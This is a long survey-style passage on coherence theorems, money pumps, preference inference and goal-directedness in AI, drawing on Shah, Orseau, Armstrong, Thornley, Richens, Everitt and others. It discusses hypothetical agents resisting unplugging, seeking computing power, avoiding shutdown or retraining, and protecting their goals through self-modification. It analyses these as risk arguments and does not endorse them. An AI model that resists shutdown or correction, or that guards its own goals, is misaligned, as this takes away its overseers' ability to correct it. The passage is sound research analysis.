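The construction needs a change if the robot's actions can affect how long it keeps running. Suppose somebody is about to unplug the robot, and it could prevent this for good by moving aside once instead of twitching. With a discount factor of 0.9, twitching now yields 1 and then nothing, while moving aside yields nothing now but 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 from later twitches. A maximiser of this total would move aside, but the real robot twitches. We can fix this by giving 1 only while the whole history agrees with the policy, and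 0 from the first departure onward. Moving aside then yields nothing, now or later, so twitching is the best choice again.

A robot that tries to twitch as often as possible has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, unlike a robot that merely twitches. Both maximise some utility function, so knowing that a robot does so isn't enough to determine which kind it is.

Shah argues that coherence arguments do not show that advanced AI will be dangerous, because looking like a maximiser of some utility function does not constrain a system's behaviour at all. Coherence arguments hold that an agent which does not behave like a maximiser of expected utility accepts avoidable losses, for instance by paying to end up back where it started. The common reasoning is that a very capable agent would presumably avoid such losses, so it should look to us like a maximiser, and maximisers are dangerous.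 Shah replies that the dangers come from goal-directed behaviour, which he leaves as an intuitive notion, and that coherence arguments do not establish that a system will be goal-directed. He points out that Omohundro's argument about AI drives starts by assuming a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world.

The warning that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe also applies only to a small, special class of functions, those that get an important concept wrong, such as what people care about. If a function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to all others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe, it is slightly wrong but no catastrophe follows.

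Shah agrees with the objection that nobody would build a machine that only twitches, but notes that it is an empirical argument about the people or processes that build agents, rather than a deduction from intelligence. He also accepts that an agent which explicitly represents a utility function and maximises its expected value would usually be goal-directed, because a function has to be fairly simple for a machine to represent it explicitly.

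### Restricting what utility may depend on

Shah's function works because it may depend on every detail of the history, so one reply is to limit what utility can depend on. Consider a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. No utility function that depends only on the city and the money left fits these choices, since the traveller ends up where they began with $150 less. A function that depends on the whole trip could fit them, because the traveller might like round trips.

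Restricting utility to the state of the world at a single moment gives the claim some content, but it also excludes reasonable goals. An author may want at least one person to read her book in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot of the world shows whether that has happened, because the records of earlier years may be lost or false. Someone who wants to play a whole song would not be satisfied with playing only the last note and falsely remembering the rest. Many moral rules concern how a person acts as well as the state that results.

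A less drastic proposal is to group histories together whenever no designer, evolutionary process or other optimiser in our world would select for one over another. A utility function must then assign the same utility to every history in a group. If a robot twitches at random, histories that differ only in the sequence of twitches belong to the same group, so no permitted function ranks the robot's actual sequence above the others. This blocks Shah's construction for such a robot. But we learn which differences optimisers select for by observing the world, so the proposal again relies on facts about what produces agents.

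Physical limits on memory also restrict which policies a system can follow. A system that receives one of two signals at each step has 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible histories after 300 steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store an unrelated action for each history, so physical policies must have some short description. This rules out nearly all the policies that Shah's construction covers, but not the twitching robot's, which has a very short description.

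Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, makes the more basic objection that coherence is not well defined for real behaviour. In the standard theory, coherence is a property of an agent's preferences at one moment, in hypothetical choices between gambles with known probabilities. Someone watching a real system sees one sequence of actions, taken over time with incomplete information. Each definition Ngo tried for this case either counted any behaviour as coherent or required a judgement about which differences matter.

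Even if utility depends only on states, a system that is indifferent between all states can do anything without violating its preferences. There is a fair case for excluding widespread indifference, since utilities drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being exactly equal. If the system has incomplete information, the observer also has to judge its choices by its beliefs. For any finite record of behaviour, some strange set of starting beliefs makes every choice in the record look best. Excluding such beliefs requires a standard for which beliefs are reasonable, and there is no agreed standard.

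Finally, no real system returns to exactly the same state. The traveller who arrives back in San Francisco is older and remembers the trip. If a person refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call this inconsistent only because we ignore their memory of refusing it. The mathematics does not require an agent to ignore such things. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of what real systems will do, and prefers the openly subjective notion of goal-directedness.

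His objection is weaker against experiments in which the researcher lists the possible outcomes beforehand and offers choices between them. Coherence relative to that list is well defined, and researchers who measure the preferences of language models can use it. Their results depend on the list, and extending them to other outcomes requires a further argument.

### Agents and devices

Another reply is that every system maximises something, but thinking of it that way is not always useful. Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, compares two programs that predict the twitching robot. One prints "twitch" over and over. The other models the whole world, works out the consequences of each possible movement, and picks the best one according to a utility function that scores the robot's actual behaviour highest. The second program is longer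 but predicts no better. Thinking of a chess program as a maximiser is useful, because an observer could in principle work through its code by hand but usually does better to ask which move would help it win.

On this view, a system is goal-directed if the best model of it is a maximiser with a particular utility function and particular beliefs. Fernandez expects most such systems to seek computing power and avoid being switched off, because an observer who knows a system's goal predicts its behaviour by imagining how to achieve that goal.

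Shah answered that this proves too much as an argument about danger. He pointed out that many non-technical people predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop wants something, yet they needn't worry that it will take over the world. A reply in the same discussion defended the definition, saying that it is also meant to cover mice, which are not dangerous, and that a system becomes more dangerous as the best model of it describes a more powerful optimiser. Another commenter observed that the test is of little use for a proposed design, because you have to work out how the system would behave before you can tell which model fits it best.

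In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the same idea into a calculation. They call a system a device if one describes it directly by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent if one describes it by the function it optimises. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by supposing that it wants to reach the ground, which doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. AlphaGo's policy network picks Go moves without searching ahead, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the huge list of numbers needed to describe the network mechanically.

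The calculation gives each kind of description a prior probability of one half and compares how well they predict the observed behaviour:

P(agent, given behaviour) = M_agent ÷ (M_agent + M_device)

Here M_agent is the prior-weighted average of the probabilities that the agent descriptions assign to the behaviour, and M_device is the same average for the device descriptions. Each agent in the calculation takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, so the agents are not ideal. The calculation averages over values of ε.

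Orseau and colleagues tried this on a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacted only to the square in front of it and its own last move. It could face 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion deterministic rules. An agent had one of four goals, each to reach a particular balloon.

For a system that ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. For one that went straight to a balloon, they favoured an agent by about 940 to one. A third system took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, and the odds still favoured an agent by almost 100,000 to one, because simple reactions rarely lead to a place so hard to reach. A utility function can therefore predict a system's behaviour well even when that behaviour is well short of optimal.

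Whether a system counts as an agent depends on which descriptions the observer considers. One system headed for a balloon, then turned round and went to another. An agent description with a single fixed goal predicted this much worse than the device description did, but one that allowed occasional changes of goal predicted it far better. The result also depends on the prior. If the prior penalises descriptions only for length, one can turn any agent description into a device description by adding a planning program of fixed length, which limits how far the agent description can ever be favoured. Penalising computing time as well reduces this problem, but if agents' planning is then exempt, everything may look like an agent. The paper suggests an extra penalty on utility functions to compensate. Orseau and colleagues accept that the result depends on the observer and describe it as a subjective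 probability.

Requiring simplicity does rule out Shah's construction, because his utility function contains a complete copy of the policy, so a description that uses it can't be appreciably shorter than the policy itself. But the evidence covers only situations the observer has seen, so we can't infer anything from AlphaGo's moves or the chess program's wins about how either program would respond to retraining.

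### Goals when rationality is unknown

Orseau and colleagues could infer goals because they assumed that agents usually choose well. Without such an assumption, behaviour does not reveal goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who knows the person's policy π completely must find a pair with p(R) = π. Every reward function satisfies this equation with some planner, for example one that ignores its input and always produces π.

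Suppose the walker from the umbrella example always leaves the umbrella at home. He may like having his hands free and choose what he likes most, or he may hate having his hands free and reliably choose what he likes least. He may also have no preferences and just never take an umbrella. All three accounts predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation can't show which is correct.

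Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest account, which often works elsewhere in science, doesn't help identify the right pair. They measured a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. One short step turns any pair into the policy, by applying the planner to the reward function. Another turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as Shah's function, which gives a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does, and a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing both the reward function and the planner adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so a person's real reward function and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

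They also conjecture, with a less formal argument, that the account we would consider reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include human biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account would have to include that difference.

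Whatever an assistant does to help a person, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour makes the assistant's loss at least half the worst possible loss. In practice, people often agree about what others want, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about rationality and likely goals that they did not learn from observation.

This also undermines any attempt to measure how far a system is from the ideal by watching it. Every policy is perfectly rational under Shah's function but makes the worst choice at every step under the negative of that function. An observer therefore has to assume something about a system's goals to infer how irrational it is, or something about its rationality to infer its goals. For example, a chess program's wins show that it is close to ideal only because we judge it by whether it wins.

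### Predicting choices in new settings

Even a perfect maximiser with a known utility function can be unpredictable outside the setting where people observed it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) make several assumptions that favour the observer. The AI acts on a causal model of the world and maximises expected utility, and the observer can see the utility values. The AI is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment. The observer must then predict what the AI will choose when something in that environment changes.

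The paper's example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Treatment 0 works for two of five equally common types of patient and treatment 1 works for three, so in training the AI prefers treatment 1. Suppose that all patients also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at a particular value, which two of the five types already have. The paper gives two causal models that agree about everything in training. In one, treatment 1 succeeds 80 per cent of the time with the drug and treatment 0 only 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 succeeds 40 per cent of the time and treatment 0 succeeds 80 per cent. The observer doesn't know which model the AI has learned, so can't tell which treatment it will prescribe.

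The effects of both treatments are known for the two types who already have that blood pressure, and these patients contribute 0.2 to treatment 1's average advantage over treatment 2. The other three types make up 0.6 of the population, and they could all respond only to treatment 1 or all respond only to treatment 2. In the AI's model, treatment 1's overall advantage must therefore lie between 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. Since that range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either choice.

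In general, let q be the share of cases that already have the new value, and let a be the advantage of one decision over another that those cases contribute. In a problem like this one, where the AI has no other information about the patient, the observer can rule out the worse decision exactly when

a − (1 − q) > 0.

Bellot and colleagues also cover an AI that maximises only approximately, in the sense that it reliably avoids a decision only if some alternative is better by more than a margin λ. The condition then becomes

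a − (1 − q) > λ.

Suppose, to invent some numbers, that nine tenths of patients already have the new blood pressure and that treatment 1 is ahead by 0.3 among them. The left side is then 0.2, so the observer can predict treatment 1 for an exact maximiser and for an approximate one with a margin of 0.1, but not for one with a margin of 0.25. The result is therefore robust to small departures from exact maximisation, and it weakens at a known rate as λ grows.

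Bellot and colleagues also relax their other assumptions. If the AI's beliefs about training can be wrong by up to 0.1 in total probability, the lower limit on treatment 1's advantage falls from −0.4 to −0.55. The AI may also have learned a proxy for the intended utility. If the proxy registers success in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the real measure does, the limit is −0.64. If there is no known relation between the two, the limit is −1, and the observer can learn nothing about the choice from behaviour in training. The same is true if the AI learns that something has changed but not how.

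To predict what a maximiser will do in a situation it has never met, we therefore need to know both its utility function and its model of the world, and there is a theorem about the latter.

### World models in imperfect agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result about imperfect agents without first proving it for ideal ones. The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, with finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities. The agent can observe the state fully and get from any state to any other. It receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, or completing either of two such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

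An agent in the theorem has a maximum depth n and a failure rate δ. For every goal of depth n or less, it satisfies

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

Nothing else about the agent matters. It may be a planner, a neural network or an enormous table, and it needn't obey any axioms of rationality. The theorem states that one can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

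√( 2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If a transition has a probability of one half and the agent has a failure rate of 10 per cent on goals up to depth 51, the error is at most 0.105. For goals up to depth 501, it is at most 0.033. Longer goals can make up for frequent failure, so an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals up to depth 501 still reveals the probability to within 0.1. The bound is much less useful for rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the first agent's error could be almost seven times the probability, so such an agent need not have learned about the transition.

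The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an action in some state leads to a particular outcome with an unknown probability, which is in fact 0.3. The agent's goal is to try the action 100 times and get that outcome either at most r times or more than r times, and it must commit to one of the two. "More than r" is the better bet when r is small, and the best possible agent switches to "at most r" when r is about 30, so the switching point reveals the probability. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only where the two bets have fairly similar chances of success, because elsewhere the wrong choice would make it fail more often than its failure rate allows.

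Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's condition, but the average error was low and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. A second theorem shows that if an agent's goals all concern the next step, its policy gives no information about the probabilities, even if the agent is optimal. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the first theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and reduces the range of goals that an agent must handle.

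The theorem of Richens and colleagues assumes something about an agent's performance, which people can measure, and its conclusion follows with a stated error. This avoids the ambiguity about "close" in the usual argument from ideal agents. But the theorem yields a world model, not a utility function. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal. Inferring goals from behaviour derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and its goals, so the goals are among the inputs. They contrast this with theorems that assign beliefs and a utility function to any agent that satisfies certain axioms. Such theorems may assign both even to a policy that acts at random and has learned nothing about its environment.

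The world model is also weaker than the name may suggest. The theorem proves that the agent's choices contain the information, but does not show whether the agent uses it to plan. The recovered model also would not settle the case of the medical AI, because the two causal models in that case give the same probabilities for everything that happens in training. An agent can be optimal for every goal in the training environment without knowing which model is true.

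An agent of this kind pursues whatever goal it receives as input, so changing the input changes its goal. The theorem holds whether or not the agent also has a lasting goal of its own that would make it resist the change.

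## Coherence theorems and agents that are nearly coherent

The usual argument that capable agents will have a utility function starts from their preferences rather than their performance. It combines a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s with the claim that a trader could take money from any agent that violates the theorem's conditions. Physical agents will at best nearly meet those conditions, so we also need to know what follows when an agent nearly meets them.

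### The theorem and the money pump

The theorem is about preferences between lotteries. A lottery gives each of several outcomes a probability, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery in which that outcome has a probability of one. The conditions are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
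- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when that chance is low enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and any third thing to the same gamble with B in place of A.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first lottery's expected utility is at least as high. No such function exists if the preferences violate any of the axioms. The agent need not calculate expected utilities, because the function only summarises its preferences.

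The theorem gives no reason to expect an AI system to satisfy the axioms. The reason usually given is the money pump, a series of trades that is certain to leave an agent worse off. The traveller who paid $150 to end up back in San Francisco is an example, if they made each trip because they preferred the next city to the one they were in. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* credits a similar case to Omohundro.

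Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, sets out the resulting argument about AI, which runs roughly as follows:

1. If an agent violates any of the axioms, somebody could offer it a series of trades that leads to a sure loss.
2. Very capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. Such systems will therefore satisfy the axioms and act as if they maximised expected utility.

Bales, a philosopher, rejects both premises. He adds that the conclusion would be uninformative without some limit on the utility function, since any behaviour fits some utility function.

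### Violations without a sure loss

Nobody has found a money pump for continuity. Bales imagines an AI that promotes wellbeing and assigns infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people. It would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of this suffering, and would pay the same to avoid a one in a billion chance. Paying a fixed price for an arbitrarily small benefit is not a sure loss, though it may look foolish. A swindler could not easily exploit the AI either. If he promised infinite value in return for £100, the AI would have to consider whether he was lying and whether the £100 would do more good elsewhere. Theorists can drop continuity and still model the agent formally, or keep it as a simplifying assumption, but the axiom does not follow from the need to avoid sure losses.

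There is a pump for independence, but its simplest version depends on a short-sighted agent. Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, yet prefers a coin toss between coffee and water to a coin toss between tea and water. It holds a ticket for the toss with tea. A trader charges a penny to exchange this for the ticket with coffee and, if the coin then lands on coffee, another penny to exchange the coffee for tea. The agent ends up with the drink its first ticket would have given it, a penny or two poorer. An agent that looked ahead would see this coming and refuse the first exchange. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore develops pumps that also work on agents with foresight, but those for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete. (The one for continuity is the penny case, which falls short of a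 sure loss.)

Writers on AI have often cited other theorems in support of the argument, but Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, found that none of them supports it. Leonard Savage's theorem derives an agent's probabilities and utilities from its preferences, but it doesn't concern losses. Dutch book theorems show that a bookmaker can offer a set of bets with a guaranteed loss to anyone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability, but they don't constrain preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest. It shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other policy can improve on it in some circumstances without doing worse in others, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

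Several readers objected to Thornley's title, and one replied with a short theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, which is negative if the agent would need to be paid. If no trader can profit from a round trip, then an agent that would pay to move from X to Y and from Y to Z must demand money to move from Z back to X. Otherwise a trader could use those three moves as a money pump. The reader acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair, and that the agent's prices don't depend on its past. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent has a utility function.

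### Whether anyone is there to exploit

A money pump harms an agent only if someone operates it. Bales points out that an exploiter would have to know the agent's preferences, want to take advantage of them, and have the means to do so. Satisfying the axioms also gives little protection against someone who meets all three conditions. Fraudsters mostly rely on false information, and investors profit from people who know less about the market. Neither requires the victim to have cyclical preferences.

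Companies face strong competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each time by two votes to one. Boards presumably continue to vote because the cycles rarely do much harm or because voting has other benefits.

Removing every violation of the axioms also has drawbacks. Developers could instead use that effort to make a system better at finance or engineering. Maximising expected utility exactly requires too much computation if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world. An AI with cyclical preferences that designs a successor with transitive ones would have to leave out one of its own preferences. The successor might then give up resources for things that the first AI considers worse. Bales concludes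 that competition and training may push AI systems towards the axioms, especially in situations they often meet, but probably not all the way. The AI researcher Katja Grace calls a similar pressure a "force".

A common reply is that the loss doesn't need a trader, because the world constantly presents an agent with choices. Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell prove a result of this kind in *A simple toy coherence theorem* (2024). An agent moves among a set of states for a fixed number of steps. The result of each action is certain, and only the final state has any value. Suppose the agent could go from any state to any other but always stays where it is. For any two states X and Y, it passes up Y when it starts in X and passes up X when it starts in Y, so if its policy is optimal, each must be worth at least as much as the other. The policy is therefore optimal only if the agent values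 all final states equally.

The proof assumes that there is no uncertainty about the present state and that utility depends only on the final state. The second assumption is needed because standing still is optimal for an agent that values standing still. Wentworth and Lorell accept this restriction and say that coherence arguments have force when an agent is mainly trying to influence something far off. Their theorem addresses the objection that nobody runs money pumps, but it can't show that a given system has distant goals.

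### Memory and incomplete preferences

The dispute over completeness depends on the difference between indifference and what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either one if a dollar is added to it. But someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar is added to the egg. If they were indifferent, the extra dollar would make them prefer the egg, so they have a preferential gap, which violates completeness. They can still choose, but their choice will be arbitrary.

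In the standard money pump for gaps, the owner of the egg swaps it for the album, which is permissible because they don't prefer the egg. They then swap the album for the same egg minus a dollar, which is also permissible, and end up with something strictly worse than what they started with. But their preferences didn't require either swap, and they can avoid the loss by following a simple rule of never choosing an option they like less than one they have already turned down.

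Thornley shows that an agent with foresight and transitive strict preferences can follow this rule without ever acting against its preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The rule could make the agent act against its preferences only by permitting some option C that is worse than B. But by transitivity C would also be worse than A, so the rule would forbid C too. An agent with foresight never makes a choice that would leave it only with options worse than what it gave up, so the rule always permits at least one option.

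Gustafsson presents a stronger money pump, in which agents with incomplete preferences are forced to take the loss. It relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still obtain, not on what it could have had earlier. One can defend that principle as a standard of rationality, but using it to predict how AI systems will behave assumes that they will ignore past options. Thornley sees no reason to expect this when taking those options into account would protect them.

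Some commenters on *There are no coherence theorems* answered that decision theory concerns only behaviour. An agent that sticks to its earlier choices may look as if it had complete preferences, increasingly so as it makes more choices. Thornley replied that if the agent swaps the egg for the album and then refuses the egg minus a dollar, we still don't know whether it would choose the album over the egg minus a dollar if it hadn't made the earlier swap.

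In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) turned Thornley's rule into a general procedure for choosing among plans. He proved that an agent following this procedure neither accepts sure losses nor passes up sure gains, even when it is uncertain about the future. He also examined whether such an agent gradually comes to behave as if its preferences were complete. In the cases he covered formally, where the agent doesn't know what choices lie ahead but chance plays no part, it never does so if no new options appear. If new options appear, some gaps in its preferences remain however many choices it makes.

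Wentworth had once argued that incomplete preferences were harmless, but in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) he and Lorell argued that agents will tend to get rid of them. They imagine choosing a pizza together, with each able to veto any change of topping. Wentworth likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy, while Lorell likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Wentworth therefore vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. If each agrees to allow some of the changes they would otherwise veto, with probabilities that keep the expected amount of anchovy the same, some mushroom pizzas are in effect replaced by pepperoni ones. Both gain, and with enough such agreements the pair would act like a single maximiser.

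In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the waste comes from the veto rule, which applies to each trade in isolation. An agent that plans ahead can deal better with gaps in its preferences. Wentworth and Lorell themselves note that their pair is oddly inconsistent, because it ignores the future when trading but not when signing contracts. They suggest that this could still describe a system whose preferences a designer or a training process shaped in advance.

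An agent can therefore avoid sure losses without complete preferences, although training might still remove the gaps if they lower average performance. Bales thinks the money pump for completeness probably does succeed if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) showed that without completeness, a standard set of axioms yields a set of expected utilities instead of one, so such an agent resembles a committee of maximisers more than a system without goals.

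### An agent that is wrong by a cent

One critic of Thornley imagined a powerful AI that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in every situation except one that will never come up. Strictly speaking, no utility function represents this AI's preferences, but that is hardly reassuring. The theorem does not distinguish it from an AI that violates the axioms all the time.

Small errors do little harm in a single choice. If an agent misjudges the utility of each option by at most ε and picks the one that seems best, it loses at most 2ε. The argument about AI depends on the converse, that an agent with small losses has something close to a utility function.

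Wentworth and Lorell say that their toy theorem extends to this case. If a policy comes within ε of the best possible result from every state, it can choose inconsistently only between final states whose values differ by at most ε. However, these differences can add up. For example, suppose there is a row of 1,000 outcomes, each worth 1 cent more than the one before, and an agent with one move left can either stay where it is or shift to a neighbouring outcome. Wherever it starts, it loses at most 1 cent by staying. Under the exact theorem, a policy of always staying is optimal only if all the outcomes are equally good, but here the best is worth $9.99 more than the worst.

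Errors can also add up over time. Suppose an agent owns one of two equally good mugs, each worth $10, and misjudges the value of each by up to 1 cent. At worst, it values its own mug at $9.99 and the other at $10.01, so it will pay up to 2 cents to swap. If the errors never change, the agent is perfectly coherent, because it maximises a fixed but slightly wrong utility function. After one swap, it would have to be paid at least 2 cents to swap back.

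A trader can keep making money only if the agent's errors about the mugs change between trades. Suppose the mug on offer always looks a cent better than it is and the mug in hand a cent worse. The agent then pays 2 cents for every swap, and after 1,000 swaps it has paid $20 and still has one $10 mug. It loses less if its error about each mug is a new random number between −1 and +1 cent at each offer. The trader then does best by charging two thirds of a cent. The agent accepts two offers in nine at that price, so 1,000 offers cost it about $1.48 on average.

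For any fixed number of swaps, a small enough error keeps the total loss negligible. With enough swaps, though, any error above zero can add up to a loss that is not negligible. Similarly, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, no tolerance was small enough for games of every length.

The agent can stop the loss by refusing to take back a mug it has given up. It then swaps once, pays 2 cents and keeps the second mug. Its preferences are no more coherent than before, since it would still favour whichever mug somebody offered it in a fresh choice. The agent would also refuse its old mug even if the trader added a dollar, and the rule wouldn't protect it from a trader with 1,000 different mugs.

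Thornley's rule deals with both problems. The agent compares each offer, counting everything it has paid so far, with every position it has turned down, including its original mug with no money spent. It can misjudge the difference between two mugs by at most 2 cents, so it will refuse any swap that takes its total payments above 2 cents, however many mugs the trader has. It will also accept an offer of its old mug plus a dollar.

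An agent with no memory could still protect itself by trading only when an offer looks more than 2 cents better than what it has. Wentworth and Lorell mention a "bid/ask spread" of this kind in connection with indifference. The agent would never pay for an equally good mug, but it would miss some swaps worth up to 4 cents to it. So an agent that nobody exploits may be protected by memory or caution rather than by nearly coherent preferences.

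### Measuring incoherence

Statisticians, philosophers and economists have proposed ways to measure how incoherent an agent is. *Measures of Incoherence* (2003), by the statisticians Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, does this for beliefs, using Dutch books. Suppose someone puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and the chance of no rain at 0.5. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket pays out, so buying both loses them 10 cents for certain. Doubling the bets would double the loss without making the beliefs any worse. The paper therefore defines the rate of incoherence as the largest sure loss that a bookmaker can secure relative to the size of the bets.

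We can reasonably measure the size of the bets in more than one way, and the choice can change who counts as more incoherent. Dividing by the total stakes of $2 gives a rate of 0.05, while dividing by the $1.10 that the person puts at risk gives 0.09. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.12 to each of ten possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, has a rate of 0.02 on the first measure and 0.17 on the second.

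Julia Staffel argues in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), drawing on joint work with Glauber De Bona, that people who can't be fully coherent still have reason to become less incoherent, because some ways of doing so bring benefits at every step. One common measure of inaccuracy adds up the squared distances between a person's probabilities and the truth, where the truth is 1 for what happens and 0 for what doesn't. Someone who gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.5 to no rain scores 0.41 if it rains and 0.61 if it doesn't. The nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, scores slightly better in both cases, at 0.405 and 0.605, and so does every point on the straight line between the two pairs. But not every route to coherence helps. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 would also make the person coherent, but they would score 1.62 if it didn't rain.

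In the 1970s the economist Sydney Afriat devised an index of how closely a shopper's purchases fit utility maximisation. Suppose that on Monday apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper spends $10 on four apples and two pears. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the shopper spends $10 on two apples and four pears. On each day the other day's basket would have cost only $8. No utility function that always favours more fruit can explain this, because each basket would have to be better than the other. Afriat's index is the largest fraction that removes the contradiction when every budget is multiplied by it, which here is 0.8. Roughly, the shopper may be wasting up to a fifth of the money. An index of 1 means that some utility function explains all the purchases, but this may show very little, because a shopper who can't afford either basket on the other day will score 1 whatever they choose.

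Afriat's index also doesn't test specifically for expected utility. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, by Federico Echenique, Taisuke Imai and Kota Saito, introduces a measure that does, for people who divide a budget between assets that pay out in different circumstances. It measures how much a person's beliefs would have to vary from one choice to the next for expected utility theory to explain all their choices. Allowing their tastes or the prices they perceive to vary instead gives the same number. In data from three large experiments, many people's choices were consistent with maximising some utility function but not expected utility.

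Preferences can also be more or less incomplete. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes ways to measure how incomplete an agent's preferences are, with separate measures for beliefs and tastes.

None of these measures limits an agent's total losses. The agent with the mugs wastes only about 0.2 per cent of a mug's value on each swap, but over many swaps it can lose twice the mug's value. The measures also cover only the beliefs and choices that somebody has tested, so a shopper's perfect score, like a chess program's wins, doesn't show whether the shopper would resist a change in tastes.

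## Goal preservation when an agent is only nearly optimal

Omohundro claimed that agents protect their goals. One paper proves a version of this claim for perfect maximisers that can rewrite themselves, and another works out what the same model implies for slightly imperfect agents. Comparing the two lets us check how well the claim holds when agents make small errors.

### An agent that chooses its successor

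*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) starts from an agent that acts in steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, whatever the environment sends back. Its belief gives the probability of each percept after each history, and its utility function scores every step between 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ, the agent's maximum total utility is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

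Each action in the model consists of a move in the world and a choice of policy for the next step, which lets the agent modify itself. The initial policy π₁ determines the first move and the next policy π₂, then π₂ determines the second move and π₃, and so on. In a variant, the agent chooses its next utility function and then follows the best policy for that function. The agent can make almost any change at any time. Neither its utility nor the environment's response depends on the change itself, so the agent incurs no penalty for rewriting its code.

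Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here. A policy takes the whole history into account, so a program that adjusts its behaviour in response to experience by a fixed rule follows a single policy throughout. The model also leaves out changes that others make to the agent, such as retraining.

Whether the agent uses its power to rewrite itself depends on how it scores an action. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

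- Hedonistic: Q(a) = E[u_next + γV(π_now)]
- Ignorant: Q(a) = E[u_now + γV(π_now)]
- Realistic: Q(a) = E[u_now + γV(π_next)]

Q(a) is the value of action a, E is the expectation over percepts, and V is the value of everything that comes later. "Now" marks the utility function u or policy π that the agent has when it chooses, and "next" marks the one that the action would give it. A hedonistic agent scores each later step by the utility function it will have at that point. Ignorant and realistic agents both score every step by their present utility function, but an ignorant agent predicts its future as if its policy could not change, while a realistic agent takes the change into account.

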